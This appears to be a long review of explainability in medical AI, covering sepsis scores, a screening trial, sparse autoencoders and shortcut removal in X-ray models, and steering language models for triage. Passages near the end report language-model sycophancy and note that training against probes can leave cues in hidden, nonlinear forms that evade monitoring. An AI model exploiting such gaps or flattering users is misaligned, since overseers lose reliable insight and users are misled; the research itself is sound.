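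Critics also say that tests reveal only the faults someone thought to test for. This is true of tests on chosen groups, such as patients without chest drains, but less true of a trial in ordinary patients, where even an unsuspected fault lowers the average result. However, a rare fault may lower the average too little to notice, and even a clear drop does not show which patients the model is failing.

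### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distrusts post hoc explanations too, but proposes building models that don't need them. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. That claim is too strong. HiResCAM exactly divides some networks' scores among the positions in an image, but it can't replace those networks because it leaves out what they recognised at each position. Rudin also objects that explanations can be incomplete, which is a better-founded criticism.

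Rudin calls it a myth that readable models predict less well, at least for data whose variables already mean something, such as age or a blood test. In a project she describes to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on fixed data. The team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. The pneumonia models also fit Rudin's claim, since the version with one curve per variable was about as accurate as a random forest.

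She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

Simple models can also be more reliable in ways that do not depend on anyone catching an error. Rudin cites COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, which needs more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A readable model also lets its user combine the score with other knowledge. A doctor who knows that a patient has just had surgery can adjust the estimate sensibly only if she knows whether the model already includes the surgery.

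Rudin seems too confident about what people would notice. She writes that the confounding in the two-hospital pneumonia study would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even an explained one. But the researchers in that study produced heatmaps and still found the colour-inverted emergency X-rays only by going through the images by hand.

Grote ultimately prefers interpretable models, but he doubts much of the case for the simplest ones. He distinguishes strong interpretability, which uses a simple model such as a regression or a decision tree, from moderate interpretability, which builds readable parts into a deep network. Strongly interpretable models are unlikely to match deep networks at reading images, and even a decision tree becomes unreadable if it has enough branches. He also cites research in which people struggled to spot errors even in quite simple models because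 they had too much information to take in.

The moderate approach keeps more of the accuracy but is harder to distinguish from post hoc explanation. Grote asks what difference it makes whether developers build a map of the network's attention into its last layers or add one afterwards. His main example is a mammography model that compares each image with learned examples of tumour margins. Its AUROC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91, and it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have compared. The fetal-age model worked similarly, and its built-in explanations did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy.

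Grote values stability, so he would choose a model that people understand reasonably well and that works consistently over one that performs brilliantly under some conditions and fails badly under others. Only tests at several hospitals can establish whether models that are easier to understand are also more stable, and a widely used sepsis score has been tested this way.

### The Epic sepsis score

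Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic record systems, released a score for predicting sepsis. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of inputs and keeps the weights small during training to avoid fitting noise. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

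Outside researchers then tested the score on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reports an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than the developer's figure. AUROCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The model's readable form evidently did not make its performance consistent across hospitals.

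Epic and the University of Michigan researchers disagreed partly over what counts as sepsis. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Explaining individual scores would not have revealed this problem, because the model may have predicted the billing codes quite well.

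The first version may also have had a fault similar to the chest drain, because it used antibiotics as an input, and doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for the first version's poor performance. Anyone with the list of inputs could have questioned this one before any hospital installed the model. But the model was proprietary, and the Michigan researchers objected to its opacity. By Rudin's definition it was a black box despite its simple form, because she counts secret formulas as well as complicated ones.

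The case therefore gives some support to both sides. Only testing could measure how weak the score was, because AUROC can't be determined from a list of weights. But publishing the inputs might have raised doubts years earlier.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, and hospitals tune it on data from their own past patients. It is much harder to interpret than the first version. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found the new one more accurate at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one.

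This does not show that complexity improved the score, because Epic had also addressed earlier criticisms of its method and added the local tuning. A logistic regression with the same corrections might have done nearly as well, and Rudin's weaker proposal would have required Epic to test that.

The table shows the new version's results when each health system sets its alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

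| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed (0–100) | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. The thresholds matter even more. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. A hospital can learn where to set its threshold only from its own results, since no explanation of a patient's score shows this.

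Even these figures overstate the score's performance. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. In Michigan, they made up 30.1% of sepsis cases. The threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases therefore caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

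By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of the sepsis score, about six months before the first outside validation of that version at several health systems was published. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan result. The comparison with drugs assumes that someone withholds a product until it has passed its tests, but nobody withheld the sepsis score.

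### A trial that counted missed cancers

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening comes much closer to what London proposes. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

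The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
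| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result meets that standard. It does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. AI also lowered the radiologists' workload, so it would be useful even if the interval cancer rates were equal.

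The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from extra cancers found at screening, not from fewer interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers, respectively, appeared later. With 93 interval cancers in both groups, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78%. Without AI, some of the 76 extra cancers would presumably have been found after the two years, and others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, so it is less likely that AI mainly added harmless findings.

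MASAI also shows that a large trial can miss a serious fault. The AI group had about 420 known cancers. If the AI had caused radiologists to miss every case of a rare type that made up 2% of them, about eight women would have been affected, and sensitivity would have fallen by no more than two percentage points. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 76.4% to 84.2%, so a loss that small would not have been detectable in the overall result. A readable model might reveal such a fault, though heatmaps probably would not.

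The trial tested the software and the radiologists together. It cannot separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of the help with detection, so it does not show whether giving radiologists more of the reasons for the model's output would have improved or worsened the result.

### What monitoring can catch

A trial tests one version of a model on the patients and scanners of its time, so a hospital has to keep measuring the model's performance to notice later changes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this with the second Epic score at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. From March to August 2024, the score ran silently, rating patients every 15 minutes without showing clinicians the ratings. The researchers calculated its AUROC for each week and found no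 decline, so the study doesn't show how well this monitoring would have worked if performance had worsened.

Weekly figures are reliable only if they cover many cases. The nine hospitals together had 5,832 cases of sepsis in 24 weeks, or about 243 a week. The two smallest, which serve remote areas, averaged about two a week each, too few to distinguish a failing model from chance. Small hospitals would have to pool their results, and a fault at one of them could then go unnoticed in the combined figures.

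The average can also hide worse performance in one group of patients. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of visits ended with the patient going home. Hardly any of these patients had sepsis, and they raised the overall AUROC because they were easy to rank as low risk. The score could get worse for admitted patients without changing the weekly figure much, so the hospital could miss the decline unless it also monitored those patients separately.

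Whether a prediction counts as an error depends on how the disease is defined. The same scores had AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 when judged against three established definitions of sepsis. A hospital that changed its definition during monitoring could mistake the change for a fault in the model, or overlook a real fault.

Monitoring becomes harder once clinicians see the alerts. The sepsis definition that gave an AUROC of 0.89 counts an infection as suspected when doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts them to do both for a patient whose organs are failing from another cause, the false alarm counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues report that sepsis rates did not change after the new version went live at their four health systems, which is reassuring, but all four had previously used alerts from the old version, so the comparison was not with ordinary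 care.

Both research teams also checked whether the score merely reflected doctors' suspicions, by counting only predictions made before doctors acted on those suspicions. At the four health systems, the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Precision rose, however, so the mix of patients had probably changed, and the score's performance may have fallen less than the AUROC suggests. This check can expose a treatment shortcut, but only because researchers already suspect one.

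A hospital learns within days whether a sepsis prediction was right, but it may wait two years to learn which cancers the radiologists and the AI missed in breast screening. In the meantime, it can track how many women they recall for further tests. The hospital can tell from a sudden change in that number that something is different, but not whether the results have become worse.

### What the rules expect of clinicians

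Lawmakers have asked for explanations as well as results. In the review *Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine*, Raghupathi (2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to provide explanations that let users understand and oversee the output. Raghupathi also reports that American device guidance asks developers to document and communicate information about their algorithms. Such requirements may achieve less than they appear to, as Rudin argued about the EU's earlier data-protection law, which left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

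American law exempts some decision-support software because a professional can review the basis for its advice, so the clinician's review replaces the regulator's. This assumes that clinicians will use the stated basis to recognise bad advice. That is reasonable if the basis is a guideline they can look up, but much less safe if it is a list of weighted inputs or a picture, since heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from biased models in the JAMA trial.

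The European requirement, as Raghupathi describes it, relies on the same assumption wherever oversight means correcting individual outputs. So does *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review that calls explainability a clinical and ethical imperative even though explanations may be unstable or misleading. Its position depends on the presence of a clinician to compensate for flawed explanations, although explanations were provided partly to help clinicians compensate for flaws in the model.

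A live trial could test the assumption directly by giving all clinicians the same alerts but only some of them the reasons. In 2023 Grote knew of no study that had tested the benefits of explanations for clinicians in realistic clinical settings. Neither of the sepsis studies examined whether seeing the score's inputs helped clinicians judge an alert. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review, found that kidney disease studies with explained or interpretable models generally did not test whether the explanations changed decisions or improved diagnosis.

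Raghupathi would match the amount of explanation to the risk. Cancer diagnosis would require comprehensive explanations, a sepsis alert would state why it had gone off, and scheduling software would need little beyond performance checks. In an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, explanations could take up time that the patient does not have. The point about emergencies is sensible, but higher stakes make it more important to catch errors without making explanations any better at exposing them.

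Disclosing a model's details to the hospital that buys it depends less on what a clinician notices at the bedside. Dutta and colleagues note that Epic lets its customers see the details of how it developed the second sepsis score. A hospital's analysts can take weeks to examine the inputs and the definition of sepsis, run the score silently on local patients, and advise against switching it on.

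## Finding and removing shortcuts inside medical image models

Usually only a model's developer can repair a fault in it. A heatmap shows the developer which region of an image influenced the diagnosis, but not which feature in that region the model used. With mechanistic interpretability, a developer might be able to find the part of the network that responds to chest drains, alter it to see whether the diagnosis changes, and then retrain the model not to rely on drains.

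### Encoding a cue and relying on it

A network encodes a cue if its activations differ between images with and without the cue. It relies on the cue if changing the cue alone would change its output. The linear probe that found patients' race in a disease network showed that the network encoded race, but not that it relied on it. *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification* (2018) reported that parts of a skin-lesion network responded to rulers, gel and reflections, but cautioned that this did not establish any causal effect on the output.

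An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a network summarises each X-ray in two numbers, one for signs of a collapsed lung and one for a chest drain, and its final layer combines them:

score = a × lung signs + d × drain

A score above 2 counts as a collapsed lung. The table compares final layer A, with a = 1 and d = 3, and final layer B, with a = 4 and d = 0.

| Patient | Lung signs | Drain | Score from A | Score from B |
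|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Healthy lung, no drain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Healthy lung, drain | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Training data with only the first two kinds of patient would not favour B over A. Both versions of the network encode the drain, and a probe would find it equally easily in either. But only A relies on the drain, so A is wrong about the other two kinds of patient.

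### Sparse autoencoders on medical images

Real networks rarely keep a separate number for each cue. They spread every concept over hundreds of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to untangle them. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, applied one to MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and their reports, which summarises each image as a list x of 512 numbers. The SAE turns x into a list f of 8,192 features and then tries to rebuild x from them:

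f = max(0, W(x − c) + b)

rebuilt x = Vf + c

W and V are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Training adjusts all four to minimise

squared error of the rebuilt x + λ × sum of the features

The second term penalizes every active feature, so the SAE learns to represent each image with only a few. Here about 0.2% of the features, or 16, were active at a time.

The features come without names. To name each one, Renzulli and colleagues gave the X-rays that activated it most to MedGemma, a medical model that handles images and text, and asked what they had in common. They then tested each name by having MedGemma use it to pick out the activating images from an equal mix of activating and non-activating ones, where guessing would be right half the time. Twenty-one different names reached about 70% accuracy or more, compared with two for MedCLIP's original numbers.

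One of the 21 features responded to a severe collapsed lung together with "multiple lines/tubes in place". Deleting this feature to remove the drain shortcut might also delete evidence of the collapsed lung.

Readable features can also be rare. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts X-ray reports. They scored each feature's name by how well it predicted when the feature would be active, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Of 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75 and 46% scored below 0.5. A feature for placing or removing chest tubes scored 0.96. The language model that named the features received only text, so it may have misnamed features that respond to something in the image.

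Bouzid and colleagues also tried steering MAIRA-2 with its most readable features, and this changed unrelated content more often than the intended content. When they strengthened a feature for phoning someone about findings, one report mentioned a collapsed lung that the original had ruled out. Evidently, changing a well-named feature can affect more than its name describes.

Many SAE papers in medicine measure how readable the features are and how much information they keep, but not whether diagnoses become more reliable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) used 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. For one of the two networks studied, a model acting as judge picked the right description out of five for 83 of 100 selected features. For the other, ten features kept 87.8% of the full network's AUROC of 0.907 on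 anatomical tasks, which is an AUROC of about 0.80. Since guessing gives 0.5, the ten features kept about 73% of the network's advantage over guessing. But the dataset excluded diseased cases, so the study could not test diagnosis.

Two recent papers do measure results. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used images of the same prostate tissue samples prepared or digitised in two ways. They trained a simple classifier on SAE features to tell the two versions apart. They then set the features it relied on most to zero and trained a second classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. They report that this improved predictions on images prepared and scanned by other methods. The best number of features to remove depended on whether the images were familiar or new, so a developer would probably need images from the new site to choose it.

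Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, reduced errors in three models that write X-ray reports. They switched off one feature at a time while a model wrote reports for 100 X-rays, and counted the clinical errors. They then kept off the features whose removal had reduced errors and doubled the strength of those whose removal had increased them. On new X-rays, an automated score of agreement with the radiologist's report rose from 28.5 to 31.4 for one model and from 22.3 to 24.9 for another. The harmful features differed between models, so each model needs its own search.

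In both studies, a test selected the features without anyone needing to understand them. The gains are evidence that access to a model's internals can improve reliability, but they are much weaker evidence that explaining those internals does.

When people do choose the components by meaning, the repair may be incomplete. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a skin-cancer network in which researchers labelled 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer as responding to red skin, plasters or rulers. They either removed these neurons or retrained the network on images with such artefacts added at random. Both methods improved accuracy on images without artefacts, where accuracy for melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. But after the researchers removed the neurons, adding a red tint to harmless lesions still reduced accuracy by more than 20%.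 Other neurons must also have made the network sensitive to redness.

### Training a model not to rely on chest drains

The most direct attempt to repair the collapsed-lung shortcut comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues described a method that leaves a cue in the network but penalises the network for relying on it.

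They chose training data in which the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly, as in the first two rows of the invented example. Of the 1,152 patients, all from Stanford's CheXpert collection, 576 had both a collapsed lung and a drain, and 576 had neither. The team kept an existing X-ray encoder fixed and trained only a final layer, which computed the diagnosis from the encoder's 768 output numbers.

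To find the shortcut, they trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the encoder's output and kept the 120 that best separated the two groups of patients. For each of these features, they gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 five X-rays with the active areas marked. The model rated from 0 to 10 how clearly the feature responded to something other than evidence of a collapsed lung.

One version of the instructions explained that every collapsed lung in the training data appeared with a drain. The other did not mention drains, although it listed "medical devices or hardware" among the possible cues. With the second version, Claude gave 38 features a score of at least 8, and these responded to drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders, among other things. This comes close to discovery, since Claude named the drain without being told that it was the problem. But the instructions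 already listed many common cues, and an unfamiliar one would be a harder test.

The team then used the selected features to score 600 X-rays. Within each diagnosis, they compared high-scoring images with low-scoring ones to find how the encoder's numbers change when the suspicious cues are present. The result is a direction, or a set of several directions, in the space of 768 numbers. Training then minimises

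total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (reliance)²

In the simplest version, reliance is the change in the diagnostic score per unit step along the direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the invented example, reliance on the drain is d. If both final layers have an ordinary loss of 0.2 and λ is 0.1, the total loss is 0.2 + 0.1 × 3² = 1.1 for A and 0.2 + 0.1 × 0² = 0.2 for B. The ordinary loss is the same for both, but the penalty makes training favour B without changing the number that encodes the drain.

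Worst-group accuracy on CheXpert was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the team trained the same final layer on balanced data, in which the drain did not predict the diagnosis. Several versions of the penalty that used the directions found with Claude's help matched or exceeded 56.0%. Penalising several directions at once worked best, perhaps because drains vary in position or because the features captured more than one cue.

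Matching the balanced result without any counterexamples in the training data is a real achievement, but 56% is poor for a diagnostic test, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Preventing a model from using the drain does not teach it to recognise a collapsed lung. The test set also had only 100 patients, in four groups of 25. A result of 14 correct out of 25 has a 95% confidence interval from about 37% to 73%, so a small lead over balanced training could be due to chance.

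The experiment also relied on some drain labels. The team needed them to select the 600 X-rays, which contained equal numbers of all four combinations of disease and drain. Every collapsed lung in the training set had a drain, so that set couldn't be used to compare collapsed lungs with and without one. The team also chose the strength of the penalty and the number of directions by worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients, which can't be calculated without drain labels. A developer who had such labels could instead assemble balanced training data, which is the approach the penalty was meant to match.

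Perfect confounding is also rare outside experiments. In the NIH test set where the drain problem was found, a fifth of the collapsed lungs had no drain, and simpler methods can learn from these cases. Even in the artificial setting, older methods that delete the drain direction from the activations did almost as well as balanced training when the team used drain labels to find the direction.

A developer who corrects one shortcut must also monitor the others. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) uses a simplified linear model to analyse training on edited images, such as images with the background replaced. In this model, edits that cover more of the shortcuts never lower worst-group accuracy, but they can lower accuracy for individual groups. Experiments with deep networks showed the same pattern. Alavi also finds that the automatic check on the edits must not accept too many bad ones.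 Claude's ratings could cause a similar problem, because penalising a feature that marks real disease would teach the model to ignore it.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. Its website, *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI*, invites companies that train or fine-tune models to get in touch. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, the company raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation and simultaneously announced a research programme on shaping what models learn in training. That is a reason to want others to replicate the result, preferably on an ordinary hospital archive with many more patients.

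### Cues that move during training

In the chest-drain experiment, the encoder was fixed, so training could change only how the final layer used the drain. Developers often train the encoder too, which can change how it represents the cue. Fel and colleagues studied this with photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The training images always showed land birds on land and water birds on water. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 51.6%, and the penalties raised it to between 93% and 97.7%.

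But a linear probe that had detected the background before training did not always detect it afterwards. When the penalty stayed on the original direction, the encoder learned to represent the background along a different direction, which the penalty did not affect. The team therefore recalculated the penalized direction every 100 training steps.

With another version of the penalty, the encoder largely stopped representing the background. This version multiplies reliance by how strongly the image shows the cue, so training can reduce the penalty by shrinking either factor. In the invented example, training could set d to zero or make the encoder stop recording the drain. Either change removes the shortcut, but if the encoder stops recording the drain, a developer can no longer use the probe to see which images contain it.

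The most troubling case involved LEACE, an older method that removes whatever a linear probe could detect. After the team applied it to a middle layer, a newly fitted linear probe there had an AUROC of only 0.59 for the background, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. The information had survived in a nonlinear form that later layers could convert back.

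A developer who checks a repair with the original probe may therefore conclude that the cue has gone when it has only moved. Testing the model on patients without drains avoids this mistake because it measures the diagnosis itself. The forum post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* also raises the concern that refitting probes regularly during training could produce models that are hard to probe at all. A small simulation by Fel and colleagues gives this some support. When they recalculated and removed the cue's direction every ten steps or fewer, the cue ended up in a nonlinear form. In most of their experiments with real networks, however, a refitted linear probe still worked.

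The same paper applies the penalty to sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to give in when a user disputes its answer. Training on preferred answers had made the model OLMo 3 more sycophantic. With the penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before that training, and the model kept the training's benefits. The original probe's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.981 to 0.931, while a newly fitted probe's remained perfect.

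### An attention head drawn to corner text

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for a shortcut in individual attention heads instead of directions. Attention heads are the components of a vision transformer that pass information between the patches of an image, 196 in this case, and each head divides its attention among the patches. On the first chest X-ray they examined, one of the model's 144 heads stood out by giving 34.6% of its attention to a single patch of printed text in the corner. An even split would have given that patch 0.5%.

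They called an X-ray affected if the head gave the top left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre. Of 200 images from a COVID-19 collection, 123 were affected. When they painted over the corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half in affected images and hardly changed in the others. The content of the corner therefore does draw this head's attention. The head may be responding to contrast more than to text, because a plain grey square over the corner drew even more attention.

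This model was trained on everyday photographs, not X-rays, so the head cannot have developed as a shortcut for any disease. To see whether the head affected diagnosis, Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the corresponding head in two classifiers that others had fine-tuned on chest X-rays. In one classifier, they also disabled two other heads. The table shows how often the predicted diagnosis changed.

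| Classifier | Heads disabled | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chest X-ray labels | 1 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Pneumonia or not | 1 | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Five chest X-ray labels | 3 | 9.8% | 11.7% |

None of the differences between affected and other images was statistically significant. If the classifiers had relied on these heads to read the text, disabling the heads should have changed the diagnosis more often in images that contained text.

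Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the shortcut is real but hidden. They argue that many components carry the same information about the text, so the others compensate when a few are disabled. The shortcut could then cause errors at a hospital that labels its images differently, and ordinary tests would not reveal the risk. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), an audit that included CheXpert, found that masking the image regions most associated with shortcuts often had little effect on accuracy. It lists this kind of redundancy as one possible reason. Another is that the shortcut evidence is already mixed with evidence of the disease.

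The simpler explanation is that the head has little influence on the diagnosis. A network trained on photographs may well contain a head that responds to high contrast near the edge of an image. A classifier built from that network can inherit the head, and so encode the text, without using that information to make a diagnosis.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that disabling three heads rules this out, because the number of changed predictions roughly doubled. But predictions changed just as often for images without the text, as expected if removing more of a network simply disturbs it more. The two extra heads are also weak candidates for carrying the shortcut. The researchers chose them for their fairly concentrated attention, but neither head ever placed more than about 9% of its attention on one patch.

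Their evidence from fine-tuning is no stronger. After they trained the whole model on 200 X-rays, the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images where it had done so before, and they suggest that training may have reinforced this preference. But the number of affected images rose only from 123 to 125 (61.5% to 62.5%), and the average strength of the preference fell. The preference may have persisted because so little training barely changed the head.

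Painting over the text in the images could separate the two explanations, because it removes the text from every component at once, so redundancy would not mask its effect. Muhumuza and Kalenzi had already made such images, but they measured only where the head's attention went, not whether the classifiers' diagnoses changed. If painting over the text changed diagnoses more often than painting over the same corner in images without text, that would be good evidence of a shortcut, found with an ordinary test of the model's output.

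## Reading a language model's internal state versus correcting its errors

Repairing the image models required developers who could retrain them. A hospital that runs a language model on its own computers may not be able to retrain it, but it could read the activations while the model runs and change them when an answer is about to go wrong. Decoding means recovering a fact from the activations, for example that a patient's message describes an emergency. Correcting means making the model act on that fact, for example by advising an ambulance. But a probe may decode the right answer from a model that gives the wrong one, a mismatch that Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) call the knowledge-action gap in *Interpretability without actionability*.

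### The arithmetic of probes and steering vectors

For every word or word fragment, a language model keeps a list of numbers, its state. Each layer adds its own results to the list, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods:

state after a layer = state before it + what the layer computes

A linear probe multiplies each number h in the state by a weight w and adds up the results:

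probe score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Researchers fit the weights and the constant b to labelled examples. Steering uses a vector v, a list as long as the state, and replaces the state h with

h + αv

where α sets the strength. To obtain v, researchers usually average the states from cases where the model did what they wanted, subtract the average from cases where it did not, and scale the difference to a length of 1.

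An invented example shows how decoding can succeed while correction fails. Suppose the state consists of two numbers. The first measures how dangerous the symptoms in a message are, and a probe classifies the message as a hazard if this number is above 2. The second number determines the advice, which is "urgent" if that number is above 2.

| Message | Original state | After adding (4, 0) | After adding (0, 2) |
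|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard that the model misses | (3, 1), routine | (7, 1), routine | (3, 3), urgent |
| Harmless | (0, 1), routine | (4, 1), routine | (0, 3), urgent |

The probe separates the two messages perfectly, but steering along the number it reads changes neither piece of advice. Steering along the other number fixes the miss and also creates a false alarm, because a fixed vector adds the same thing to every patient's state. The model's advice needs to depend on the danger, and adding a constant can't create that dependence here. In a real model, later layers might respond differently to the same vector for different patients, so only an experiment can show what happens.

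### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

Basu and colleagues ran such an experiment on 400 triage cases, 144 of which physicians judged to be hazards. Half the cases were physician-written vignettes, and half were real messages about Medicaid patients. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, caught 65 of the hazards and raised 40 false alarms among the 256 harmless cases. A linear probe on the model's internal states distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

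The team then tried four ways to make the models act on such information. The first used Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. For each type of hazard, they set the 20 most closely related concepts to chosen values. For the second, they trained an SAE on Qwen and fixed the 20 features most related to hazards at their average level in cases the model had caught. The third was what they call activation patching. They chose the layer for it with the logit lens, which applies a model's final readout to an earlier layer to see which words rank highest there. The fourth added a "truthfulness separator vector".

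| Model and intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, truthfulness vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, truthfulness vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
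| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Steerling's best result with hazard concepts came from switching them off, but random concepts did about as well, so the concepts' meanings evidently did not affect the result. The patching and the truthfulness vector are nearly the same procedure. Both add the difference between the average state for hits and the average state for misses (hits minus misses), one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

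The truthfulness vector at strength 10 raised the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80 of 144, or from 45% to 56%. This may overstate the benefit, because the team computed the vector from the same 65 hits and 79 misses they used to test it. They ran out of computing time to test a random direction at strength 10, but the result at strength 5 suggests that the direction mattered. The paper also does not report how steering affected the harmless cases, so the model may have given urgent advice more often without getting better at recognizing hazards. If the rate of urgent advice rose by as much in the harmless cases as in the hazards, the 15 extra hazards caught would have come with about 27 extra false alarms.

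The SAE's failure is weak evidence about SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on 62,662 tokens (words or word fragments), fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes training on tens of billions. About 1,455 features were active for a typical token, so Basu and colleagues' SAE was not very sparse. Their edit may also have been too weak, since editing random features had no effect either and no test showed that editing this SAE could change any answer. Basu and colleagues suggest instead that later layers compensated for the edit. An SAE can also miss information that the model uses. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of credit decisions, steering showed that information about race affected the outcome, but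 the SAEs revealed no feature for race.

### How large the gap really was

Basu and colleagues calculated a gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting the model's sensitivity (45%) from the probe's AUROC (98%). These numbers are not comparable, because sensitivity depends on the threshold and AUROC does not. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the probe was correct in 96% of cases and the model in 70%. However, the probe had learned from hundreds of cases labeled by the physicians, whereas the model had only a short instruction.

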